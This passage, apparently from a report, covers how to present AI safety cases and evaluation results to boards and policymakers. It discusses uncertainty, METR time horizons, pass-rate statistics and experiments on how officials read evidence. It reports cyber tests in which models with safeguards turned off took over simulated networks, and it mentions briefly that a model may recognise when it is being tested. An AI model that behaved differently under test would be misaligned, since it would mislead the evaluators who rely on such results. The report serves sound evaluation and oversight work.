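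Barrett and colleagues suggest using a panel of language models to produce these estimates, which other people could then reproduce. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may well make the same mistakes. A board should at least know whether a probability of 0.6 came from data, engineers or a model.

### Would four ratings be better than one?

Because the number is so unreliable alone, Barrett and colleagues propose a display with short written explanations and four parts: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. In their example, the numerical confidence is low, which they expect would rightly lead the decision-maker to ask questions. They haven't tested the display, and recommend that developers test any such graphic in a randomised trial, with people other than its designers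 collecting the feedback.

The strongest support for any part of it comes from two experiments by Schneider and colleagues with 2,140 American adults in 2020. People saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some versions labelled the evidence as high quality, others labelled it as low quality, and one version in the second experiment had no label. People who saw no label reacted much like those who saw "high quality". People who saw "low quality" trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective.

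The effects were small, and these people weren't making decisions for anyone else. But the result suggests that readers who aren't told the quality of the evidence may assume it is good. Much of the evidence about AI comes from new and imperfect tests, so the label is probably worth including.

The rating for agreement is harder to defend. Barrett and colleagues would rate agreement as high when parties with different incentives, such as regulators, had thoroughly reviewed the case. That is a good standard, but a director would see only the word "high". The independent adviser agreed to the Nimrod safety case without reading its reports. The display should name the reviewers and state what they read and what they disputed.

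Boards may also give the number more weight than the other three ratings. Quality Digest reports that a Wharton study of 21 experiments found that people comparing options consistently favored numbers over star ratings, bar charts and verbal descriptions. If boards behave the same way, they will pay the most attention to the number, which is the least reliable part of the display. A director might also treat the four parts as four separate reasons for confidence, although reviewers may agree only because they all read the same evidence.

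The biggest omission is the probability and size of the harm. All four parts are about how well the developer has supported its claim. Barrett and colleagues do want the developer to define "unacceptable risk", for example as a probability above X% of losing more than $Y billion. The display should include that definition, with the developer's own estimate beside it.

A revised version for the cyber example might look like this. All the entries are invented.

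| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is serious harm? | Very unlikely: about 2% a year (range 0.5% to 6%) that the system helps cause a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Our limit is 3%. |
| How good is the evidence? | Low quality. We have tested the emergency protocol once and have not tested how quickly we would detect a new type of attack. |
| Where is the argument weakest? | Staff may not follow the protocol under pressure. |
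| Who has checked it? | Two outside reviewers read the full case. One thinks that detection would take weeks. |
| What would most increase confidence? | A realistic test of detection, which would take a month. |

The table has no figure for overall confidence because nobody could defend one. The last row uses the calculation for the kind of comparison it can support. The first row gives the estimate as a word, a number and a range, and the top of the range exceeds the limit beside it. A director might still approve the release, but would have to explain why it couldn't wait a month for the test.

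## How can evaluation scores be reported so that non-specialists read them correctly?

Non-specialists are most likely to read a score correctly when the count it is based on, the test conditions and the margin of error appear right beside it. Developers and testers seldom provide all three. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 published AI results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

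Three well-known results are easy to misread. Readers can mistake a biology trial that found no clear effect for proof that AI doesn't help, and a perfect score on a hacking test for a forecast about real companies. Many people also misunderstand the vertical axis of METR's graph of AI progress.

### "No significant difference" in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing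 a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI help completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers correctly reported "no significant difference". This means only that chance could explain the gap, but a legislator could easily take it to mean that AI doesn't help novices. The legislator needs the interval to find out how large an effect the trial could have missed.

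The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval means a rate with AI between about 1.6% and 17%. So the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers later calculated that, at the actual success rate, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

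Someone who wanted to alarm the legislator could also quote the trial selectively. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025), which is significant by the usual standard. But the researchers compared several tasks, first among all participants and then among the regular attenders, so one significant result could well be luck. They also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in AI's favour, and two-sided tests would roughly double those p-values.

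The most informative analysis combined all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with AI help were also more likely to reach the step. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a small benefit seems more likely than none.

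The date of the trial matters as much as the interval. The participants mostly used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best. They were also novices, mostly undergraduates, working in a laboratory that was already equipped. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Even a regulator who quotes the interval correctly would be relying on a trial of older models if they applied the result to a model released in late 2026.

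### A perfect score on an undefended network

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The meaning of that result changes with each condition the reader learns:

| What the reader knows | What the result seems to show |
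|---|---|
| The models took over the network in every completed run | The models can break into any company |
| The safeguards were off | They might do so for someone who gets past OpenAI's safeguards |
| Nobody was defending the network | They might do so if nobody at the company notices and responds |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | They might do so once the attacker already has some access |

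The last row is much narrower than the first, but it is still serious. Turning the safeguards off is the right way to find out what a model can do, because attackers will try to get around them. Some companies also have nobody watching their networks overnight. The setup error is harder to interpret because it wasn't a deliberate part of the test and its effect on the result is unclear. The best remedy would be to rerun the test without the error.

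Other conditions made the test harder, and a briefing should mention them too. The institute had hardened the network and hadn't deliberately planted a way in, and both models had to do original security research. The briefing should also give the cost, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, which many criminals could afford.

A report that says a model succeeded in "every completed run" should also say how many runs were started and how many were completed. If a model succeeds in 5 out of 5 runs, we can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is above 55%. That figure rises to 74% with 10 out of 10 and 90% with 30 out of 30. Unfinished runs probably don't matter if a server crashed, but they may well count as failures if the model exhausted its budget.

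A success rate can also hide partial progress. Claude Mythos Preview took over an easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts, but UK AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Readers who see only the success rate might think the model usually made little progress. Defenders would want to know the average too, because an intruder can do a lot of damage before taking over the whole network.

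Results also depend heavily on which test the presenter picks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in one set, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the "elite". A presenter could truthfully say that GPT-6 Astra won every completed run or that it failed every elite challenge. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide, since the model did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones.

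In another set, the model solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". That may be more relevant than a success rate when an attacker can keep trying, but the reader needs to know how many attempts the model made.

One short sentence can give both a result and the condition it depends on. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports in a single sentence that GPT-5.5 had fully solved a simulated attack, though only on a network without active defences. Someone who copies that sentence into a briefing will probably copy the condition too.

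### What METR's graph measures

METR's graph plots each AI model's "time horizon" against its release date. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. The hours therefore measure task difficulty, though many people read them as how long a model can work alone. When models complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

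To calculate the horizon, METR gives each model a large set of tasks, several times each, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%. It is 80% when *t* equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter than *h*. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%.

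A manager can't safely hand over every task shorter than a model's time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who doesn't know which of these groups a new task belongs to still has to check the work.

The graph isn't a forecast of job losses either. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in versions before November 2026 they were self-contained and a computer could score them. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, because someone who already knows the code would often be faster. In a January 2026 list of misreadings, METR (2026) notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen.

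According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), the people who over-interpret the graph include chief executives who have made radical changes of strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments.

The spacing of the vertical axis causes a subtler mistake. On the usual graph, each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same amount, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. The first jump is therefore much easier than the second, but a legislator who judges the pace of progress by the height of the line could easily treat them as equal.

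### How precise is the graph?

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its limit was. A slide that gives only "12 hours" for Opus 4.6 makes the estimate seem far more precise than it is.

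Ordinary choices in the analysis also change the estimate. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is slightly better than it really did. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to just over 7 hours. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and considers it pointless to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of its predecessor.

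METR has revised the graph several times:

- In January 2026, it introduced a larger set of tasks and recalculated 14 models. The new estimates were mostly within the old intervals, according to METR (2026).
- In March, it corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.
- In May, it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.
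- On 20 November, it published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update includes work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A board shown the summer version of the graph won't see any of this, so the slide should include the version's date.

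The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of this analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too, and the analysis did not test for this.

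Even a growth trend should be reported with the period it covers. METR gives a long-run doubling time for time horizons of six to seven months, or threefold to fourfold growth a year. Newsroom America gives four months, or eightfold growth a year. The figures probably describe different periods, since METR also noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months before January 2026. Lee warned in April that some of the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

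A caption could prevent most of these mistakes:

> Each point is an AI model. A higher point means the model can complete harder software tasks about half the time. We measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, so a point's height does not measure how long the model can work alone or which jobs it can do. The vertical bars show how uncertain each estimate is. Small differences between models may be due to chance.

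### How sure is a pass rate?

Most evaluation results are simpler than METR's: a model passes some share of a set of tests. The standard error measures how much that share would typically vary by chance if someone drew a different set of similar questions. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its score is 0.8 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 0.028. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so the result is 80%, give or take 5.5 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. A slide can present the result as "80% (160 of 200; probably between 74% and 86%)" without mentioning standard errors.

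The formula works badly with few attempts or with rates near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for 10 successes in 10 attempts, as though the model could never fail. Wilson's interval works better for small samples. It gives a range of about 11% to 60% for Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts.

That range also means the later version's 6 successes in 10 attempts are only weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large between their scores would occur more than a third of the time. The later version's success on a second simulation is stronger evidence.

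The other common error is to treat related questions as independent. If the 200 questions are 20 scenarios, each worded ten slightly different ways, the true margin of error could be up to about three times as wide. METR's older set of about 230 tasks came from about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR allows for this by drawing whole families at random when it calculates its intervals.

A standard error shows only how much a score might vary by chance. It doesn't account for a test that leaves out defenders, a model that recognises the test, or questions that don't resemble real use, so a very large test can have a tiny standard error and still measure the wrong thing. It also doesn't measure confidence in a whole safety case.

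### Did the new model really do better?

Developers often compare a new model with the previous one on the same questions. Suppose the old model answered 160 of the 200 questions correctly and the new one answered 170. If each model had answered a different set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.8 percentage points. The range around the 5-point improvement would be about −2 to 12 points, so the improvement could easily be luck.

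But both models answered the same questions. The ones that both got right, or both got wrong, don't help anyone tell them apart. Let *b* be the number that only the new model got right and *c* the number that only the old one got right. The standard error of the difference is then:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The answer depends on how often the models disagree:

| Only the new model was right | Only the old model was right | Improvement | Standard error | 95% range |
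|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 questions | 4 questions | 5 points | 2.1 points | 1 to 9 points |
| 30 questions | 20 questions | 5 points | 3.5 points | −2 to 12 points |

The scores are 80% and 85% in both rows, but only the first row is fairly good evidence that the new model is better. A reader can't tell from the two scores which row applies, so the author should also report the disagreements or the range for the difference. The models METR evaluates also attempt the same tasks, so METR can compare two of them somewhat more precisely than their separate intervals suggest.

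The disagreements can also matter individually. In the second row, the new model got 20 questions wrong that the old one got right. If the questions tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a board would want to see those 20 before welcoming a 5-point improvement.

### Who reports what was tested?

Reporting standards are meant to make authors supply such details every time. STREAM, published in 2025, covers how developers report evaluations in the documents they publish with their models. It includes a three-page template and starts with chemical and biological tests, which is sensible because those tests bear on some of the worst possible harms. Laws leave developers a lot of freedom in how they word their results, so a voluntary template could make a real difference.

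A template still depends on somebody filling it in, and Reuel and colleagues note in Evaluation Cards (June 2026) that developers haven't widely adopted earlier ones. Their system instead combines public descriptions of tests, records of results and information about models, and shows readers any gaps a developer has left.

The system also separates tests that share a name. For example, a report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" could refer to any of several tests. An Evaluation Card links that score to a particular version with 500 problems, then to a category of problems and the scoring rule. A director doesn't need to see all these levels, but an adviser comparing two developers' scores does.

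When Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models and 635 tests, the missing details were often basic. About 94% of results lacked the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, and about 96% lacked the limit on answer length. For tests of AI agents, the evaluation's plan and limits were always missing. The median test had only 10.7% of the documentation the system checks for.

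These figures cover only the public records that the system could read. A developer may have recorded a setting privately or published it in a long report that the system didn't include. Without the temperature, an outsider can't repeat the test exactly, though the result may still be correct. Details were missing more often when developers reported their own results. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a score for the same model and test, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average and developers supplied none.

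Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of pairs of a model and a test. The main concern is that hardly anyone repeats anyone else's work. The one party is often an outsider. Only the developer had reported results in 15.1% of cases for tests of agents and 0.8% for safety tests.

When several organisations reported comparable scores, 52% of the 181 groups of scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't allow for chance, so this figure may be less alarming than it looks. On a 30-question test, scores can differ by more than 5% if only two answers change between runs. A warning based on the standard error would be more useful.

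It is also worth checking summaries against the full text. The paper's abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, but the main text gives 12 and 101,955. The difference doesn't affect anything important, but a reader who quotes the abstract will repeat figures that the main text doesn't support.

### One record, two views

Evaluation Cards present the same record in two views. The default is a summary for policymakers and other non-technical readers. The research view lists missing settings and shows how tests differed, for example that two scores are 0.07 apart and that the testers used different temperatures. The summary view replaces the list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

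The summary view describes each test under three fixed headings: what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for. It also shows who reported the score. Readers can switch views for more detail, which keeps the short and long versions from gradually becoming inconsistent.

The researchers based these choices partly on interviews with technical evaluators, AI engineers and people working in policy. All the policy interviewees said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. All of them also wanted to know who had reported a result, and most wanted to know whether someone else could repeat it. Several said that scores from different tests are hard to compare. So they wanted a shorter account that still includes the reasons for doubt.

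One interviewee called the cards better than other ways of reviewing results, and another said "it's huge" how much time they save. These comments are encouraging, but they show only that people liked the cards. The researchers plan further usability tests, in which they could show officials each view and ask what the score means, since even a plain sentence can be misunderstood.

The summary view's explanation of a score can be as short as "Higher scores rank higher", which is fine for a mathematics test. On a test of hacking ability, however, a higher score means a more dangerous model, and a legislator scanning several cards could easily mistake the model with the highest score for the safest. The explanation "A higher score means the model is better at attacking networks" would prevent this.

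It is also hard to write a single "main caveat" for a result such as the December network test, which has at least three. If there is room for only one sentence, it should name all three: "The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and the models started with extra access by mistake."

### A headline, a sentence and a table

The biology trial is a good test of these ideas because its result is so easy to turn into false reassurance. "AI gives novices no help in the lab" is short and wrong. "AI more than doubles the risk", based on the top of the interval, would be just as misleading. An accurate headline has to include the uncertainty:

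> Small trial leaves open whether AI helps novices with virus lab work

For someone who reads one more sentence:

> In a 2025 trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. So few succeeded that the results are consistent with AI either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it sharply.

The table gives a decision-maker enough information to question the result. It has a row on what the trial can't be used for. It also includes who paid for the trial, because the policy interviewees cared about where results come from.

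| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the trial measure? | Whether novices could complete three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks |
| What happened? | With AI: 4 of 77 (5.2%). With the internet only: 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| How uncertain is the result? | The success rate with AI could be from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate |
| Did AI help with anything? | Probably a little: people with AI tended to get further through the tasks |
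| Who ran it and who paid? | Researchers led by Active Site. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body |
| What can't it tell us? | How much today's models would help, or how much any model would help an expert |

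## Which features of evidence do officials notice, and can layout change that?

Officials respond strongly to the size of an effect, but much less to the number of people it reaches or the way researchers measured it. In experiments, American officials' judgements followed scale more closely when they saw two options side by side or had the arithmetic done for them. A short explanation of how researchers got a result made officials more likely to still believe it weeks later. These experiments were about schools, housing and other public programmes, so applying them to AI safety takes some guesswork.

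### A thousand times the impact for ten times the money

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies, many of them senior, whose work involved evidence about programmes. Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and valued each one by giving the highest cost at which they would fund it, from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

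The descriptions varied at random in scope (how many people a programme reached), persistence (how long its effects lasted) and outcome type. The outcome was either a final one, such as people's health, or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement for a health group.

Toma and Bell combined the three into person-years of impact. Suppose a programme reaches 1 million people and gets an extra 10% of them to click on the advertisement. If 1 in 100 of those extra people joins the group, and the effect lasts a year, the impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years.

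The value officials placed on a programme rose by only 0.33% for each 1% increase in its impact (90% interval 0.21% to 0.45%), according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, the government's summary of the experiment. This ratio, called the elasticity, would have been 1 if officials had valued programmes in proportion to their impact. Both accounts of the experiment say that value rises by 33% when impact doubles, but that approximation works only for small changes. At a constant elasticity of 0.33, doubling the impact raises the value by about 26%, a tenfold increase in impact multiplies the value by about 2.1, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by only about 10.

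Officials were more sensitive to persistence (0.58) than to scope (0.24) or outcome type (0.23). They valued a programme that reached ten times as many people only about 1.7 times as much. The least sensitive quarter of officials valued the weakest programmes almost as much as programmes with a thousand times the impact.

This may not be a mistake, since an official may gain something from launching any new programme, however many people it helps. But when Toma and Bell asked members of the public how much a programme's value should change if its impact rose tenfold, the typical answer was tenfold. So people apparently don't value programmes the way they think they should.

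The economist Markus Goldstein points out in the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* that the answers were closer to first impressions than considered decisions. But many participants came through their agencies' evidence offices, so they may have paid more attention to impact than most officials would.

### What a comparison or a calculator adds

Toma and Bell also tested two aids. One showed officials two versions of the same programme side by side, and the other was a calculator that converted each possible total cost into a yearly cost per person who benefited.

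| Layout | Elasticity | Value of a programme with ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| One programme with the calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |

The difference between the two aids could easily be due to chance, but both clearly worked better than the plain description. The calculator only gave officials figures they could have worked out themselves, so at least some of their insensitivity came from the difficulty of the arithmetic rather than from their preferences.

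Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials gave to weak programmes. Officials valued the best programmes about the same with or without an aid, so the aids seem to have helped them recognise when a programme had little effect.

With the side-by-side layout, officials could easily tell which of the two versions on the screen was better, but they distinguished less well among the weaker versions, even though some had a hundred times the impact of others. A director may therefore learn from a comparison which option is worse but not how much worse.

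Officials who had already used one of the aids were no more sensitive to impact when they next judged a programme without it. One training session therefore probably wouldn't be enough, and a board would need the comparison or the calculation in every paper.

Nobody has tested the two aids together on officials. Among 500 members of the American public, the combination raised elasticity from 0.21 to 0.60, an increase roughly equal to the sum of the two separate effects.

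### Results count for more than methods

A director also has to judge how far to trust a number. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, studied this with 2,079 staff in American state and district education offices. They saw pairs of hypothetical studies of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and chose the one that would be more useful for a decision in their own area. Nakajima left out the studies' findings so that people couldn't choose the one they agreed with.

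Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, who work with Harvard's People Lab, which studies government, did include findings in *What policymakers want* (2026). In November 2025 they emailed about 228,000 local government employees, and 1,713 took part. Each participant saw four tables comparing two programmes on 15 features, such as cost, political support and how researchers had evaluated the programme. Participants then chose which programme, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for full use.

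This is a conjoint experiment. The researchers vary every feature at random, so a programme with a large effect is as likely to be cheap as expensive, and as likely to come with a good study as a bad one. Because these other features average out, the researchers can measure the influence of effect size by comparing how often people recommend programmes with a large effect and programmes with none. The choices in Nakajima's study worked in much the same way.

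Both outcomes were choices. The table gives the change in the probability that officials chose a study or programme, in percentage points.

| Change in the evidence | Education officials, who saw no findings | Local officials, who saw findings |
|---|---|---|
| A larger sample | +10.9 (2,000 pupils instead of 500) | +3.2 (5,000 people instead of 20) |
| A randomised experiment | +1.4 (instead of an observational study) | +2.2 (instead of a focus group) |
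| A large effect instead of none | | +28 |

Neither difference for randomised experiments was statistically significant, even though the method matters a great deal. Families who choose a charter school may differ from those who don't, so a difference in pupils' scores may be due to the families rather than the school. When a lottery decides who gets a place, the pupils who win one should be similar at the start to those who don't.

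The education officials did care about other features of the studies. They were 14 percentage points more likely to choose a study of ten sites than a study of one, and 11 points more likely to choose a study from a place with nearly the same poverty rate as their own than from one with a very different rate. These preferences are reasonable, since a programme that worked in one unusual district may not work elsewhere.

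Sample size seems to have mattered much less when officials could see the results. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including the number of features people had to compare, so the difference could have several causes. But Spohn and colleagues also found a halo effect: officials rated the evidence for a programme as more trustworthy when the programme's effect was large, even though nothing else about the study differed. A large effect also counted for as much when it came from a focus group as from a randomised experiment.

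The way the researchers expressed the effect mattered too. In one scenario, a programme with a large effect lowered a city's eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%. Officials might read that the rate fell by 25%, by 1.5 percentage points or by half a standard deviation. These all describe the same result, but across the scenarios officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the percentage change than when they saw either of the other two measures.

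Only 0.7% of the people invited took part. Most participants were managers and other staff, and 2.5% were elected officials. Those who took part may well have been more interested in research than their colleagues, which makes their indifference to method more surprising.

A label might help officials take rigour into account. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Use of Evidence in U.S. State Governments*, ran a similar choice experiment with civil servants in three US states and found that an "evidence-based" rating shifted their preferences towards programmes with more rigorous evidence. Officials can apparently use information about rigour when somebody else has interpreted it for them. But they may then depend on whoever awards the label, so a developer shouldn't award its own.

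### A short explanation lasts longer

An explanation gives readers more useful information than a label. In a second experiment, Nakajima asked the same education officials to predict how much charter schools in an unnamed city would raise maths scores. On average they guessed 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

Some officials then read researchers' estimate of 0.25, with a range from 0.16 to 0.34. Others read the same estimate with a short, plain explanation of how researchers had reached it. Everyone predicted the effect again, and once more six weeks later. The study measured belief by how far people moved from their first guess towards the estimate.

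At first the explanation made no difference. Officials in both groups moved about 35% of the way towards the estimate. Six weeks later, those who had seen only the numbers were 7% of the way there, compared with 20% for those who had also read the explanation. For someone who started at the average guess of 0.03, the prediction would have risen to about 0.11 in either group, then fallen to about 0.05 without the explanation or 0.08 with it.

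People still forgot a lot, but with the explanation, more than half of the initial change lasted. The explanation may have given them a reason to believe the number, or just made it easier to remember. When Nakajima asked what had informed their views on charter schools, 35% of officials who had read the explanation mentioned research, compared with 18% of those who had received no estimate.

The explanation didn't change what officials recommended. In the later survey, they ranked five education issues by importance for their own area, and those who had read the explanation ranked charter schools about the same as those who hadn't. This was a weak test of whether beliefs affect decisions, because someone can become more optimistic about charter schools and still think school funding is more urgent. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a better-informed board will choose differently.

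*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that people in experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. They also responded little to the width of confidence intervals, as did the members of the public who read ranges around official statistics. Both habits could affect how officials read safety results.

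### Does ideology matter more than strong evidence?

Although officials are indifferent to method, an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States suggests that evidence matters to them and that they don't simply follow their politics. Each official saw strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Conservatives tend to favour two of these (a crime-reduction strategy and stand-your-ground laws), and liberals the other two (cash assistance and rent control). Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote.

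*Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, a Good Authority article by the study's researchers, reports that strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. The study measured stated support, which is closer to an opinion than a choice.

The effect of ideology on how officials rated the evidence varied by policy. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but that gap disappeared when the evidence was strong. On cash assistance, conservatives were less persuaded than liberals, even by strong evidence. Ideology made little difference for the other two policies.

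These officials responded to the strength of evidence, while those in the People Lab experiment mostly ignored it. One possible reason is that strong and weak evidence came in entirely different messages here, such as a review of many programmes and a news story about one, while in the People Lab tables the method was one row among 15. The strong messages may also have described more impressive results, so this experiment doesn't show that officials were responding to rigour itself. But the contrast is a good reason to put the quality of a test next to its result, not in a separate row far from it.

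### Laying out a release decision

None of these studies concerned AI safety, and their participants mostly judged benefits, not harms. Applying the findings to a release decision is therefore an inference. The example below is invented.

A developer's chatbot answers questions about medicines and sometimes recommends a dangerous dose. The board can release it to everyone with a new filter, or only to paying customers with the current filter. A typical board paper might state on page 2 that the new filter "cuts dangerous answers by 90%", and on page 9 that the current one lets through one in 1,000 of them. A director who remembers the 90% will probably favour the wider release.

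The revised version puts the options side by side and counts the same harm for both. It assumes that each person asks about one dose a year and that 1 in 20 people who get a dangerous answer follow it.

| | Everyone, with the new filter | Paying customers, with the current filter |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask about a dose in the first year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Dangerous answers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
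| People who follow a dangerous answer | About 50 (25 to 90, allowing for chance) | About 50 (40 to 60, allowing for chance) |
| How we tested the filter | 100,000 questions written by the team that built it | 100,000 real conversations chosen at random |
| Why the test matters | Patients may ask in ways the team didn't think of. If the filter only halves dangerous answers in real use, about 250 people will follow one. | These are questions people really asked, so the result should be close to what happens after release. |

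The new filter is ten times better, but ten times as many people would use the chatbot, so the expected harm is the same. Directors could have worked that out from the two separate pages, just as the federal officials could have done the calculator's sums, but many probably wouldn't have.

The last row separates the options. It describes the weakness of the first test in ordinary words and as a number of people, because a phrase such as "non-representative sample" may mean little to a director. A label such as "low-quality evidence" would be shorter, but the board wouldn't learn from it what could go wrong. The obvious next step is to try the new filter on real conversations before deciding.

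The assumption that 1 in 20 people follow a dangerous answer also needs checking. If the true figure is 1 in 5, both totals rise to about 200. The comparison stays the same, but the board might then decide that neither option is acceptable.

Toma and Bell caution that decision aids can give too much weight to whatever they make easy to judge. This table counts a dose that causes nausea the same as one that kills. It also leaves out the 9 million people who would go without the chatbot under the second option, some of whom might get worse advice elsewhere. Severity and loss of access each deserve a row if the developer has evidence on them.

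Whoever chooses the second column also has a lot of influence. The new filter would look excellent next to a chatbot with no filter. The release team shouldn't choose the alternatives alone, and one alternative should usually be a delay. The Office of Evaluation Sciences suggests that officials make several funding decisions on the same day so that they can compare proposals. A board considering only one release could compare it with the last one it approved, using the same measure of harm.

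Counting people in this way works for fairly common harms but is a poor guide to catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people has the same expected toll as 100 certain deaths, but many directors would not want to treat the two alike. For such risks, the probability and the number of people who could die should be in separate rows.

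## How can a format be tested before a real decision depends on it?

The most informative test is to give people the same safety case in different formats, hide a flaw in some of the copies and compare how often readers of each format find it. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for AI safety cases with real decision-makers, or even a simpler comparison of formats. A developer may have run one privately.

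### The closest evidence so far

The closest published experiment used summaries of AI systems' risks and benefits, not safety cases. For *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 235 people online in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 people in legal roles whom they treated as compliance experts, and 105 members of the public. Each participant read about two hypothetical supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates, one in a full report and the other on a short card. After each, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system.

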